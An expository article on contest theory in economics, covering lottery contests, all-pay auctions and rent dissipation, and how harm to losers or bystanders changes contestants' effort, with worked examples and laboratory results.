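# Contests whose winner imposes harm on losers and bystanders

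## How contests work, and who can be harmed by their outcome

In economics, a contest is a competition in which the effort each participant spends affects who gets the prize and is not refunded, whether they win or lose. Effort can mean money, time, soldiers or lawyers' hours. The prize is whatever the winner gains, such as an office, a piece of land or a monopoly. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) gives the examples of parties that advertise for votes, litigants who pay lawyers, states that raise armies and cities that bid to host the Olympic Games. *An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) adds sports and patent races. Contests differ from ordinary trade, in which people exchange things they already own, because participants compete over who will own something.

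Most contest theory deals with how much the rivals spend. But a winner can also harm the rivals it has beaten or people who never took part, and some contests risk an accident that would harm everyone. To see what such harm changes, one needs to know how contestants behave without it.

### The lottery contest

Every contest model needs a rule that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning, which economists call the contest success function. The simplest version comes from a model in Gordon Tullock's 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking* (reprinted 2001). Hillman and Long (2017) explain in *Rent Seeking* that effort in Tullock's model works much like buying lottery tickets. In the plain lottery contest, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so someone who buys 30 of 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning.

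Suppose that n rivals compete, that each values the prize at V, that all of them know this, and that each cares only about its average gain. Contestant i spends eᵢ, and everyone together spends E. The contestant's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends:

(eᵢ / E) × V − eᵢ

One more unit of effort costs 1. It also raises the chance of winning, by (E − eᵢ)/E². The contestant therefore keeps adding effort until the extra chance is worth exactly what it costs:

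V × (E − eᵢ) / E² = 1

Equal rivals face the same calculation and end up spending the same amount e, so E = ne. Putting this into the condition gives

e = V(n − 1)/n² for each contestant, and E = V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

These efforts form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing only its own effort. Corchón proves that this is the only equilibrium of the lottery contest between equals.

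When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25 on effort. Each wins half the time, for an average of 50, which leaves 25 after subtracting its effort. If one contestant raised its effort to 35 while the other stayed at 25, it would win 58% of the time, but its average payoff would fall to about 23. Cutting its effort to 15 instead would lower its payoff to 22.5.

Both could do much better by agreeing to spend 5 each. Their chances would still be even, and each would net 45 on average. But a contestant that expects its rival to spend 5 does best by spending about 17, which nets about 60 on average, so each has a reason to break the agreement. Corchón observes that equal contestants would therefore all gain from a ban on the contest, because each spends only to keep the chance it would have had anyway.

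When one party to a contest puts in more effort, its rival may respond with more effort or less. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) centres its model on this interdependence, in which each party's effort changes the reward the other gets from a given level of effort. If the prize is worth V and the rival spends e, the best reply is to spend √(eV) − e. With a prize of 100, the best reply grows as the rival's spending rises to 25, then shrinks, and is zero if the rival spends 100 or more.

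Contestants who value the prize more also spend more. Hillman and Long show that in a two-person contest, efforts and chances of winning are both in the same ratio as valuations. If Anne values the prize at 100 and Bob at 50, she spends about 22, he spends about 11, and she wins two times out of three. Their total effort is about 33, whereas two contestants who each valued the prize at 100 would spend 50 between them. A third person facing those two would do best to stay out if they valued the prize at 50 or less, because even their first unit of effort would cost at least as much as it brought in. Harm affects contests in the same way, since what a contestant stands to lose changes what winning is worth to it.

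### When the highest bid always wins

Luck plays a large part in the lottery contest. In the all-pay auction, at the other extreme, the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays what they bid. Tullock's general formula connects the two by raising each contestant's effort to some power before calculating their chances of winning. With a power of 1, the formula gives the lottery contest, in which a contestant who spends 60 against 40 wins 60% of the time. With a power of 5, the same spending wins 88% of the time, and as the power grows without limit, the bigger spender's chance of winning approaches 100%.

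No fixed bid is stable in an all-pay auction. Suppose two rivals each value the prize at 100. If both bid 40, either could bid 41 and be certain to win. If one bids 41 and the other 40, the lower bidder pays 40 for nothing and would do better to bid zero. The higher bidder could then win with a bid of 1, but lowering the bid that far would give the other a reason to bid again. They can't settle at 100 each either, because each would do better by bidding nothing.

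Choosing a bid at random can be stable. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, show that two equal rivals each pick a bid between 0 and V, the value of the prize, with every amount in that range equally likely. Against such a rival, a bid of x wins with probability x/V, so it brings in x on average, and it also costs x. Every bid in the range therefore has an expected payoff of zero, and neither rival has a reason to depart from the pattern. The average bid is V/2, so the two rivals together spend V on average.

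Adding rivals leaves the expected total of the bids at V, because each contestant tends to bid less as the field grows, with the average bid falling to V/n. Hillman and Samet also find equilibria in which some potential contestants always bid zero and the others still spend V between them on average.

Total bids vary widely around the average. In a single round with a prize of 100, two bids might add up to almost nothing or to nearly 200. The Cato Institute's *Rent Seeking 101* reprints a teacher's account of auctioning $100 to students, who put their bids in envelopes. The teacher keeps every bid. The teacher calls this a "Tullock lottery", but the highest bid wins, which makes it an all-pay auction. The teacher sometimes makes $50 or more after paying out the prize. One such round doesn't necessarily mean that the students miscalculated, but an average profit across rounds would. Hillman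 and Long note that spending more than the prize is worth on average requires some kind of emotion or irrationality.

Unequal valuations reduce spending here as well. If Anne values the prize at 100 and Bob at 50, Anne never needs to bid above 50. Bob stays out half the time, and together they spend 37.5 on average.

### Rent dissipation

Economists call a privileged benefit of the kind that people lobby or fight for a rent. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the contestants together spend competing for it. With equal rivals and a prize of 100, the two models give these figures:

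| Rivals | Lottery contest: each spends | Lottery contest: total | All-pay auction: each spends on average | All-pay auction: average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Early writers on rent seeking mostly assumed that dissipation was complete. Tullock objected that it need not be, because average and marginal cost can differ. In the two-person lottery contest, a contestant's last unit of effort adds only about one unit to expected winnings, but all 25 units together add 50, leaving a surplus of 25. With n contestants, the fraction dissipated is (n − 1)/n, so the surplus shrinks towards zero as more rivals enter. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies tournaments in which candidates spend money or effort to prove their ability. It finds that, under one simple set of assumptions with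 a single prize, the candidates waste the same fraction.

It is harder to say how much real contests dissipate. Hillman and Long point out that outsiders can seldom observe what contestants spend, and that winners tend to credit their own competence. Researchers partly rely on models in place of the missing data, but the results depend on assumptions that are also difficult to check. For example, contestants spend less if they are risk-averse, or if they are groups seeking a benefit that all their members will share, since each member would rather leave the work to the others.

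Effort in a contest can be productive. Corchón distinguishes fights over monopoly rights, which a planner concerned with social welfare would stop, from contests that produce something useful, such as research and development, which the planner might subsidise.

### Who bears the harm, and what causes it

Rent dissipation covers only the contestants' losses, not the effects of what the winner does with the prize. Yet the earliest examples in this literature already had victims outside the contest. In 1967 Tullock wrote about tariffs, monopoly and theft. Firms that compete to become a monopolist use up resources, and the winner then charges higher prices to customers who took no part in the contest. Hillman and Long distinguish the losses caused by the struggle for the monopoly from those caused by the monopoly's existence. Similarly, thieves use up time and resources on planning before they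 take anything. The theft itself leaves total income unchanged because it only moves money from one person to another, but it makes the victim poorer.

Harm of this kind has to be measured against a baseline, and *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) uses the situation in which nobody gets the prize. One of its examples is a patent on a way of cutting production costs, which only one firm in an industry can acquire. That firm's profit and market share rise while its competitors' fall, and the harm to each competitor is the amount of profit it loses as a result of the sale. In a bad case, the patent ruins them. A firm cannot protect itself by refusing to bid, because a competitor may still get the patent.

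Such cases differ in who bears the harm and what causes it. The harm may fall on the losers, on people outside the contest, or on everyone including the winner. Its cause may be the winning itself, the effort that went into the contest, or an accident that somebody could have prevented. In the patent example, the losers bear the harm and winning causes it. The owner bought the patent to have exactly this effect on competitors.

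Jehiel and colleagues mention decisions about where to put environmentally hazardous plants. Suppose that several companies bid for the right to build one, and that smoke from the winner's plant drifts over a nearby village. The villagers are bystanders because the outcome harms them but they take no part in the contest, and no contestant counts their loss. If the village had bid to keep the land as it was and lost, the same smoke would be a harm to a loser, and the village would have weighed that harm in deciding how much to bid.

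An arms build-up does harm before the contest is decided. If two states arm themselves in a dispute over territory, the weapons are the effort, and they endanger people on both sides and in neighbouring countries. The danger depends on the rivals' total spending and may remain even if neither takes the territory. Sabotage also affects others through effort, but its effects are more mixed. Hillman and Long note that sabotaging one contender helps all of that contender's other rivals.

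Harm can also depend on chance, as when firms race to be first with a powerful new technology that could fail disastrously. Each firm decides how hard to work and how much precaution to take, meaning anything that makes an accident less likely but slows the firm down or costs money. A month of extra testing may prevent a catastrophe, or it may let a less careful rival win. A local accident may harm only bystanders, while a shared disaster destroys the stakes of every contestant, including the one who caused it.

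The prospect of such damage does not necessarily make contestants more cautious. In the lottery contest, a contestant adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. A harm can change that decision only if it falls on the contestant and the contestant's own effort affects how likely or how large it is. A company therefore leaves smoke over the village out of its calculation. Even a loss that the contestants suffer may not change their effort. If both rivals for a prize of 100 will lose 40 whatever they do and whoever wins, each still spends 25. Other losses depend heavily on who wins, or on how fast the winner got there. So for each kind of harm, one has to ask whether it affects a contestant's decisions and, if it does, whether it pushes the contestant towards more effort or less, towards entering or staying out, and towards care or haste.

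## Harm to the losers raises the stakes

Suppose two firms compete for a patent that will earn its owner 100, and the loser's existing business will lose 100 once its rival has the patent. The winner gains 100 and avoids a loss of 100, so winning leaves a firm 200 better off than losing. Each firm will therefore compete as hard as it would for a patent worth 200 that did the loser no harm, but it can expect to end up 100 poorer than in that contest, because both winning and losing leave it with 100 less.

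*A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior* (Linster 1993) gives a general analysis of contests like this one, in which the losers still care who won.

### A value for every possible winner

In Linster's model each contestant has a list of values, one for each possible winner. Anne's list might have 100 for her own victory, 0 for Bob's and −50 for Carol's. Write vᵢⱼ for what contestant i gets if j wins, and pⱼ for j's chance of winning. Contestant i then chooses its effort to make this as large as possible:

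Σⱼ pⱼvᵢⱼ − eᵢ

Two older models are special cases. If every entry except the contestant's own is zero, the result is Tullock's contest. If all members of a group put the same value on a victory by any one of them, the result is a contest over a public good, which Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg analysed in 1990.

When somebody is certain to win, the chances add up to 1, and one can rewrite the payoff as

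vᵢᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ(vᵢᵢ − vᵢⱼ) − eᵢ

Contestant i's prize spread against j is vᵢᵢ − vᵢⱼ, which is what i gets by winning minus what it gets when j wins. *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) calls this i's "reach", because it is the most i would pay to be sure of winning if j were otherwise certain to win. Anne's spread is 100 against Bob and 150 against Carol.

Effort can change only the chances in this formula, and the chances multiply only the spreads. If someone added 50 to every entry on Anne's list, she would be 50 richer whatever happened, and she would spend exactly as much as before. Under the lottery rule, one more unit of effort by i lowers each rival's chance by eⱼ/E², so i keeps adding effort until

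Σⱼ≠ᵢ eⱼ(vᵢᵢ − vᵢⱼ) / E² = 1

Each active contestant has such a condition, and solving all the conditions together gives the equilibrium. According to Klose and Kovenock, Linster argues that a solution exists unless the contestants are indifferent to the outcome.

Harms and benefits therefore affect spending in the same way. Someone who gets 100 by winning, 50 if a friend wins and nothing if an enemy wins will spend the same as someone who gets 50 by winning, nothing if the friend wins and −50 if the enemy does.

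The rule needs care when the contest may end without a winner. *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (Blavatskyy, 2010) studies such contests, in which the contestants' chances of winning add up to less than 1. Suppose the organiser of a two-person lottery contest keeps 25 tickets, and nobody gets the prize if one of them is drawn. Each contestant gets 100 by winning, −100 if the rival wins and 0 if nobody does. In equilibrium each spends 37.5. Now add 100 to the payoffs for winning and for losing to the rival, so that the three payoffs become 200, 0 and 0. Each contestant now spends about 48, because winning is still 200 better than losing to the rival but is now 200 better than a draw, up from 100. To leave effort unchanged, the 100 would have to be added to the payoff for a draw as well.

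### The same harm for every loser

Let n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and let every loser suffer a harm of D. The prize spread is then V + D against every rival, so each contestant spends what it would spend on a harmless prize of V + D:

e = (V + D)(n − 1)/n²

Each contestant wins V with a chance of 1/n and suffers D the rest of the time. After subtracting the effort, it expects

(V + D)/n² − D

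In the patent example V and D are both 100, so each firm spends 50. It wins half the time, so the gain of 100 and the loss of 100 average out to zero, and the effort leaves it with −50. The same spread of 200 can arise in other ways, with very different results for the contestants:

| Winner gets | Loser gets | Each spends | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | −100 | 50 | −50 |
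| 0 | −200 | 50 | −150 |

The contest in the last row has no prize, so the two contestants spend only to avoid being the victim. Someone who saw only the contestants' spending could not tell the three contests apart.

People seem to bid more to avoid a loss than to win an equal gain. In *Property Rights and Loss Aversion in Contests* (Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam, 2018), pairs of students bid in a lottery contest over 25 rounds. Some pairs started each round without a prize, and the winner received 180 tokens. In other pairs, both students started with 180 tokens, and the loser had to give them up. The winner ended up with 180 tokens more than the loser in both versions, before subtracting bids, so the equilibrium bid was 45 in both. Students who could only gain the prize bid 53.7 on average, and students who could only lose it bid 71.9, about a third more.

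Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If giving up a prize hurts λ times as much as failing to get one, the equilibrium bid rises from V/4 to λV/4. The result depends on what people treat as their starting point. An older model, which measures gains and losses from each player's initial budget, predicts equal bids in the two versions, both below 45. The students lost tokens they had just received, which is quite different from a firm losing its business to a competitor. Still, the experiment suggests that Linster's formula may understate how much effort a harm provokes.

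With no contest, nobody would have the patent, nobody would suffer from it, and every firm would get zero. The rivals do worse than that when (V + D)/n² is less than D, which happens once D exceeds V/(n² − 1). Total effort is (V + D)(n − 1)/n, and it exceeds the value of the prize once D exceeds V/(n − 1). For a prize of 100:

| Rivals | Each spends if D = 100 | Total effort if D = 100 | Each expects if D = 100 | Rivals do worse than with no contest if D exceeds | Total effort exceeds the prize if D exceeds |
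|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | −50 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 133.3 | −77.8 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 18 | 180 | −98 | 1.01 | 11.1 |

When a contest has many contestants, even a slight harm to the losers is enough to make everyone regret the contest. If ten rivals compete for a prize of 100 and losing does no harm, each expects to gain only 1 after subtracting the value of their effort, so a small harm can outweigh that gain.

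Contestants who together spend more than the prize is worth are acting rationally, because they are competing over V + D. They still spend (n − 1)/n of that amount. Rent dissipation exceeds 100% only because it compares their spending with the prize alone. It also leaves out the harm to the losers. When ten rivals compete for a prize of 100 and each risks a loss of 100, they spend 180 in total, and the nine losers lose another 900 between them.

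### Why nobody stays home

A firm that stays out of the patent contest leaves the patent to its rival and loses 100. If it competes, it expects to lose only 50. Both firms would prefer that neither competed, but if one spent nothing, the other could win the patent for almost nothing.

A larger harm makes this trap tighter. Competing leaves a contestant better off than staying out by (V + D)/n², an amount that grows with D, even as the contestant's expected payoff falls. If D rises from 100 to 300 in the two-firm case, each firm spends 100 and expects −200, yet the advantage of competing over staying out has doubled from 50 to 100. (This takes the rivals' efforts as given. A firm that could bind itself in advance to stay out might change what the others do.)

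Bullock and Rutström (2007), in *Policy making and rent-dissipation*, tested how people behave in a related trap. Each of two players started with $10 and could spend up to $6 of it on lobbying, which moved money from the player who spent less to the player who spent more. Equal spending moved no money, so if both spent nothing, both kept their $10. In equilibrium, each spends $4 and ends up with $6. A player who spent nothing against a rival's $4 would finish with $1.20.

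After five practice rounds, 28 students played this game once for money. They spent $4.57 on average. Only one spent nothing, and more than a quarter spent the full $6. Bullock and Rutström had thought some might hold back for their common benefit, as about 20% of people do in experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players both gain from cooperating but each gains more by cheating. They suggest that their instructions, which openly described a struggle over transfers, may have discouraged cooperation. Their game differs from Linster's contest in that the amount at stake depends on what the players spend and luck plays no part. But in both, a player who does nothing is exposed to whatever the other one does.

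Whether contestants can leave greatly affects how well threats work. *Optimal allocations of prizes and punishments in Tullock contests* considers an organiser who wants as much total effort as possible and has a fixed sum to divide between prizes and punishments. If contestants cannot leave and prizes and punishments cost the same, the organiser should put the whole sum into a single punishment. If contestants can leave, the best design combines one prize with one smaller punishment, whatever the two cost, because people will leave a contest that mostly threatens them.

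### Rivals with different things to lose

Harm need not fall on everyone equally. Suppose that Anne and Bob both value a prize at 100, that Bob will suffer 100 if Anne wins, and that Anne will suffer nothing if Bob wins. The spread between winning and losing is then 100 for Anne and 200 for Bob. In a two-person lottery contest, efforts are in the same ratio as spreads. The threat of harm raises Bob's effort from 25 to 44.4 and lowers Anne's from 25 to 22.2. Bob wins two times out of three, but his expected payoff falls from 25 to −11. Anne's falls from 25 to 11, even though she faces no harm herself.

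With three or more contestants, it also matters who would suffer from whose victory. In both of Linster's examples, which Klose and Kovenock restate, winning is worth 1. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how much one contestant shares in another's success.

One example places the contestants along a line, like parties of the left, centre and right. Each party values a win by its neighbour at γ. The left and right parties value each other's wins at γ², which is less. Solving the conditions for effort gives:

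- total effort = 2(1 − γ)/(3 − γ)
- the centre's chance of winning = (1 − γ)/(3 − γ)

When γ is 0.5, the left and right each spend 0.16 and the centre spends 0.08, for a total of 0.4. The centre has a 0.2 chance of winning, and the left and right each have a 0.4 chance. If γ were zero, so that nobody cared which rival won, all three would have equal chances and would spend a total of 0.67.

The centre spends less because it has less to lose. Whichever rival wins, the centre is 0.5 worse off than if it had won itself. The left party is also 0.5 worse off if the centre wins, but it is 0.75 worse off if the right wins. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the left party's payoffs restates this difference as harm. Winning is then worth 0.5 to the left party, a centre victory is worth zero, and a right victory is worth -0.25. The subtraction doesn't change any party's effort.

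A victory for the centre would be best for the three parties taken together. Their values add up to 2 if the centre wins and to 1.75 if either of the others does, yet the centre is the least likely winner. Klose and Kovenock show that it would not bid at all in an all-pay auction with the same values. The centre still fares better than its rivals. Its expected payoff, net of effort, is 0.52, compared with 0.44 each for the left and right, because it does tolerably well when either rival wins and puts in little effort.

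Linster's other example sets two allies against an isolated opponent. Each ally values the other's victory at γ and the opponent's at zero, and the opponent gets nothing if either ally wins. The formulas are:

- total effort = 2/(3 + γ)
- the isolated player's chance of winning = (1 + γ)/(3 + γ)

When the allies have nothing in common, γ is zero, and each of the three players wins a third of the time. When γ is 0.5, each ally spends about 0.16 and the isolated player about 0.24. Total effort falls from 0.67 to 0.57, and the isolated player's chance of winning rises to 43%. As γ approaches 1, that chance approaches 50%, and the two allies together spend no more than a single contestant would.

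Friendship weakens the allies because each is tempted to leave the fighting to the other. An ally that would gain nearly as much from its partner's victory as from its own has little reason to put in more effort, while the isolated player faces two rivals whose victories are equally bad for it. In a companion article on military competition, *A rent‐seeking model of international competition and alliances*, Linster (1993) confirmed the conjecture that an alliance may become less effective as the allies' interests align more closely.

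The two examples differ in who benefits from shared interests. On the line, a higher γ makes all three contestants spend less and makes the centre less likely to win. In the alliance, a higher γ makes only the two friends spend less, while the outsider, who shares in nobody's success, spends a little more and wins more often.

### An experiment with allies

Linster, Fullerton and colleagues tested the alliance model in a laboratory in *Rent-seeking models of international competition* (2001). Linster, Slate and Waller summarise the results in *Consolidation of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* and apply them to defence contractors, who increasingly bid for weapons projects as partners. They wanted to know whether partnership would lead the contractors to spend less on research.

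The participants were undergraduates at the University of New Mexico, 18 in each of two sessions. They played in groups of three, with two partners against one opponent. Each student kept the same role throughout but met different people in each round. After two practice rounds, they played 40 rounds for money. At the start of each round, every student received 50 francs, an experimental currency, and decided how much to spend on the contest. Each student received a share of the prize equal to their share of total spending, and each partner also received an amount equal to part of the other's share. Everyone knew what the prize was worth to each player, and after each round the students saw how players in their role had done on average.

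The partners shared more closely in each other's success in session 2 than in session 1. Values of 90 and 110 francs for the partners and 80 for their opponent, with γ rising from 0.1 to 0.8, reproduce the published predictions. Spending came out as follows, in francs, with the burden-sharing figures taken from the last 20 rounds:

| | Session 1: predicted | Session 1: actual | Session 2: predicted | Session 2: actual |
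|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 58.90 | 57.33 | 46.8 | 42.93 |
| Spending by the two partners | 43.37 | 41.43 | 27.42 | 27.40 |
| Part of the partners' spending that came from the one who valued the prize less | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The partners' total spending was close to what the theory predicts, but they divided it differently. In session 2, the theory predicts that the partner with less to gain would leave nearly all the spending to the other, but that partner paid about a third of it. The joint total was still close to the prediction because when one partner spent too much, the other tended to spend too little.

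The opponent's behaviour also departed from the theory. Subtracting the partners' spending from the total gives a predicted rise in the opponent's spending from about 15.5 francs in session 1 to 19.4 in session 2, but the opponent actually spent about 15.9 and then 15.5. The opponent's share of the prize grew from 28% to 36% only because the partners cut back.

Totals this close to the prediction are unusual. Sheremeta, in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that participants in the median experiment spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. Dividing the prize may have helped, since a lottery adds luck and the excitement of winning. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, compared divided prizes with lotteries, using groups of four and a prize of 80. When each unit of effort cost the same,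 as it did in the New Mexico experiment, dividing the prize brought average effort somewhat closer to the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the students still lost money on average.

Tight budgets may also be part of the explanation. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits analyses of data from 30 Tullock contests. Those analyses found that overspending first rises and then falls as budgets grow relative to the prize. The New Mexico students had budgets of only about half what the prize was worth to them.

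The theory is better at predicting whether effort will rise or fall than at predicting its level. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that most predictions about the direction of change hold up in the laboratory, even though participants overspend. The New Mexico experiment fits that pattern, since total spending fell when the partners' interests moved closer together. The experiment gives weaker support for what the model implies about harm, because a student who spent nothing kept all 50 francs no matter who won.

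### What contestants know, fear and can afford

In Linster's model, contestants know one another's lists of values. Real rivals may know roughly what a patent would earn but have little idea how badly losing it would hurt someone else. Anne spends 22.2 because she knows that Bob has 100 to lose. If she wrongly believed that he had nothing to lose, and that he believed the same of her, she would spend 25. When contestants know only their own values, each has to consider what the rival's value might be and what the rival might believe about theirs. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games via Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging* (2022) notes that there is no known formula for equilibrium effort in that case, even when the contestants are otherwise alike and their values are independent, and uses a learning algorithm to approximate it. The simple result that harm adds D to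 the prize therefore depends on D being common knowledge.

The contestants in the model are also risk-neutral, so they care only about their average payoff. In the patent example, after paying for effort, the winner gains 50 and the loser loses 150. If the patent were worth 200 and did no harm, the winner would gain 150 and the loser would lose 50. A risk-neutral firm spends 50 on effort in either case. A firm with reserves of 140 could survive losing the harmless contest but not the harmful one, so it might well treat the two differently. For most risk-averse contestants, adding the same amount to every payoff changes behaviour because it changes how rich they are after winning or losing.

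Fear of a large loss doesn't necessarily make people fight harder, because effort is spent whether they win or lose, and it leaves the loser poorer still. Treich shows in *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games* that risk aversion always lowers effort in contests between equals if the contestants are also prudent, which roughly means that they save more when their future income becomes less certain. The evidence is mixed. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy report that risk-averse participants spend less in most experiments. In the experiment with the 180-token prize, however, students who had chosen riskier gambles beforehand bid about 5 tokens less per round than the others, after allowing for their earlier bids. The New Mexico experiment can't resolve the question, because a student who receives a share of the prize faces no lottery, so attitudes to risk don't affect the equilibrium.

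Finally, the model lets contestants spend as much as they like. In theory, a budget matters only if it is too small to cover the equilibrium effort. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) tests this with groups of three students competing for 180 tokens, where the equilibrium bid is 40. Students with a budget of 90 tokens per round bid 46 on average, those with 180 bid 70, and those with 540 bid 46. A larger budget gives people more room for costly mistakes, which could explain why bids rose but not why they then fell. Baik and colleagues think the richest students cared less about winning another 180 tokens. To check, they gave another set of students a budget of 180 tokens plus a fixed payment they could not bid, and these students also bid less than those with the 180-token budget alone.

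A harmful contest can be less damaging when budgets are too small to cover the equilibrium effort. If neither firm in the patent example can spend more than 30, both will spend 30. Their chances are still even, and each expects to lose 30, compared with 50 if budgets were unlimited. If only one firm has this limit, its rival benefits. The richer firm spends about 47, wins 61% of the time and expects to lose about 25. The poorer firm expects to lose about 52, slightly more than if neither had a limit.

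## When it matters which rival wins

If every loser suffers the same harm D whoever wins, rivals in both the all-pay auction and the lottery contest compete as if a prize of V were worth V + D. In an all-pay auction, two firms bidding for a patent that is worth 100 to its owner and costs the loser 100 would together spend 200 on average. Each would expect to end up 100 worse off, the same amount it would lose by letting its rival have the patent. Under the lottery rule, each would expect to lose only 50.

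Often, though, a loser is harmed more if one rival wins than if another does. A direct competitor might use the patent to take most of a firm's customers, whereas a firm from a neighbouring industry might take only a few. Economists call this an identity-dependent externality, meaning an effect on a loser that varies with which rival wins. In the lists of values, contestant i faces one whenever vᵢⱼ and vᵢₖ differ for some pair of rivals j and k. Anne faces one if she gets 100 by winning, 0 if Bob wins and −50 if Carol does. If she lost 50 in either case, she would still be harmed, but she would not care which of them won.

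Linster's formula covers both cases under the lottery rule. In his examples, everyone spends something and has some chance of winning. When the highest bid always wins, a contestant with moderate preferences may drop out, and two contestants in identical positions may fare quite differently.

### Reach, radicals and centrists

In *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, Klose and Kovenock assume that reach, their name for the prize spread, is mutual, so the left party would spend as much to stop the right as the right would to stop the left. Reach is then a kind of distance, and two contestants are close if each values the other's victory almost as highly as its own.

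The paper uses this distance to define two types of player. A radical belongs to every pair whose reach is the greatest in the contest, and anyone else is a centrist. For Linster's parties of the left, centre and right, with γ at 0.5, the reach is 0.75 between left and right and 0.5 between the centre and either of them. Left and right form the only pair with the greatest reach, so both are radicals.

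In Linster's other example, two allies face an isolated opponent. The opponent has a reach of 1 against each ally, while the allies have a reach of 0.5 against each other. The opponent is the only player in both of the pairs that tie for the greatest reach, which makes it the sole radical. It is a radical because it has no allies, and its opinions need not be extreme.

If all the reaches are equal, there are no radicals. Klose and Kovenock point out that a three-player contest of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary all-pay auction in which each player values the prize at the common reach. One such case is a contest in which every loser suffers the same harm.

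### Why the centrist bids nothing

Suppose left, centre and right compete in an all-pay auction. Each gets 1 by winning and 0.5 if a neighbour wins, and left and right each get 0.25 if the other wins. Klose and Kovenock prove that there is only one equilibrium, in which the centre bids nothing while left and right each bid a random amount between 0 and 0.75, with every amount equally likely.

Left and right are behaving like any two rivals who value a prize at 0.75. The centre's difficulty is that it has to outbid both of them at once. A bid of x beats one radical with probability x/0.75 and beats both with the square of that probability. Since winning is worth 0.5 more to the centre than losing to either rival, a bid of x changes its expected payoff by

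0.5 × (x/0.75)² − x

The centre's expected payoff is negative for every bid between 0 and 0.75. A bid of 0.05 wins once in 225 auctions and brings in about 0.002 on average, which is less than the bid. A bid of 0.75 always wins, but the centre pays 0.75 to gain 0.5.

In a lottery contest, a small effort gives a more useful chance of winning. If left and right were the only contestants, each would exert an effort of 0.1875. The centre would then join in, because its first small amount of effort would bring an expected gain a third larger than the effort itself.

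Either radical would lose by copying the centre and staying out. If the left did so, the centre and the right would bid against each other up to 0.5 and each win half the time, leaving the left with 0.375 on average. By bidding 0.5, the left could win for certain and keep 0.5 after paying its bid.

Adding centrists does not help the middle. With a hundred more parties between left and right, each would still have to outbid both radicals, and its reach, averaged over the two, would still be less than 0.75. None would therefore have a reason to bid if no other centrist did. The same equilibrium survives however far the centrists outnumber the radicals, although Klose and Kovenock's proof that it is the only equilibrium covers just the three-player case.

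Costs and budgets can change the result. Klose and Kovenock note that a centrist who can compete at lower cost than the radicals may start bidding again. A tight enough limit on what one radical can spend may also give a centrist a better chance. The result also depends on making losers pay. Funk showed in 1996 that the centrist can win an auction where only the winner pays.

### Two allies and an outsider

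The isolated player in the alliance example always bids. If it stayed out, it would get nothing as a bystander, and the allies would never bid more than 0.5 against each other. It could then do better by bidding 0.5, which would win outright and let it keep the other 0.5.

The allies have more choice because one can leave the bidding to the other. In one equilibrium, one ally bids nothing, while its partner and the isolated player each bid a random amount between 0 and 1. These two bidders together spend 1 on average, which is the value of the prize, and each expects a payoff of zero. The idle ally expects a payoff of 0.25, because its partner wins half the time and it values that win at 0.5.

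Each ally would prefer to be the idle one, and the theory doesn't predict which of them will be. In *An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in auctions where only the winner pays. One bidder's victory helped or harmed the other two, who had to coordinate without letting each other down and sometimes failed to do so in the laboratory.

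A second equilibrium treats the allies alike. Each bids nothing about 40% of the time and spends 0.22 on average, while the isolated player spends 0.34. All three expect 0.16. With γ at 0.5, the two rules compare as follows:

| Contest | Rule | Total spending | Who wins | Sum of the three payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, centre and right | Lottery | 0.40 | Centre 20% | 1.40 |
| Left, centre and right | All-pay auction | 0.75 | Centre never | 1.00 |
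| Two allies and an opponent | Lottery | 0.57 | Opponent 43% | 0.71 |
| Two allies and an opponent | All-pay auction, one ally idle | 1.00 | Opponent 50% | 0.25 |
| Two allies and an opponent | All-pay auction, allies behave alike | 0.78 | Opponent 50% | 0.47 |

In both examples, the all-pay auction makes the worst outcome for the group more likely. The size of the loss depends on how the bids are used. If they are bribes, somebody receives the money, so the only loss is that the wrong contestant wins more often. For left, centre and right, this lowers the average total value of the outcome only slightly, from 1.80 to 1.75. If the bids pay for lawyers or soldiers whose work achieves nothing else, the extra 0.35 of spending is also lost, which is a much larger loss.

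### Identical players, different payoffs

The two allies have the same values and costs, yet one has an expected payoff of 0.25 and the other has an expected payoff of zero. This cannot happen in an ordinary all-pay auction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed in 1996 that each player's expected payoff in such an auction is the same in every equilibrium.

Ron Siegel's *All-pay Contests* (2009) extended this result to a broad class of contests in which each player cares only about whether it wins. Each player then has a single reach, and the ranking of those reaches determines the payoffs, so finding the payoffs doesn't require working out the bids. With one prize and equal costs of bidding, the player with the highest reach expects the difference between its own reach and the second highest, and everyone else expects zero. If Anne values a prize at 100, Bob at 50 and Carol at 30, Anne expects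 50.

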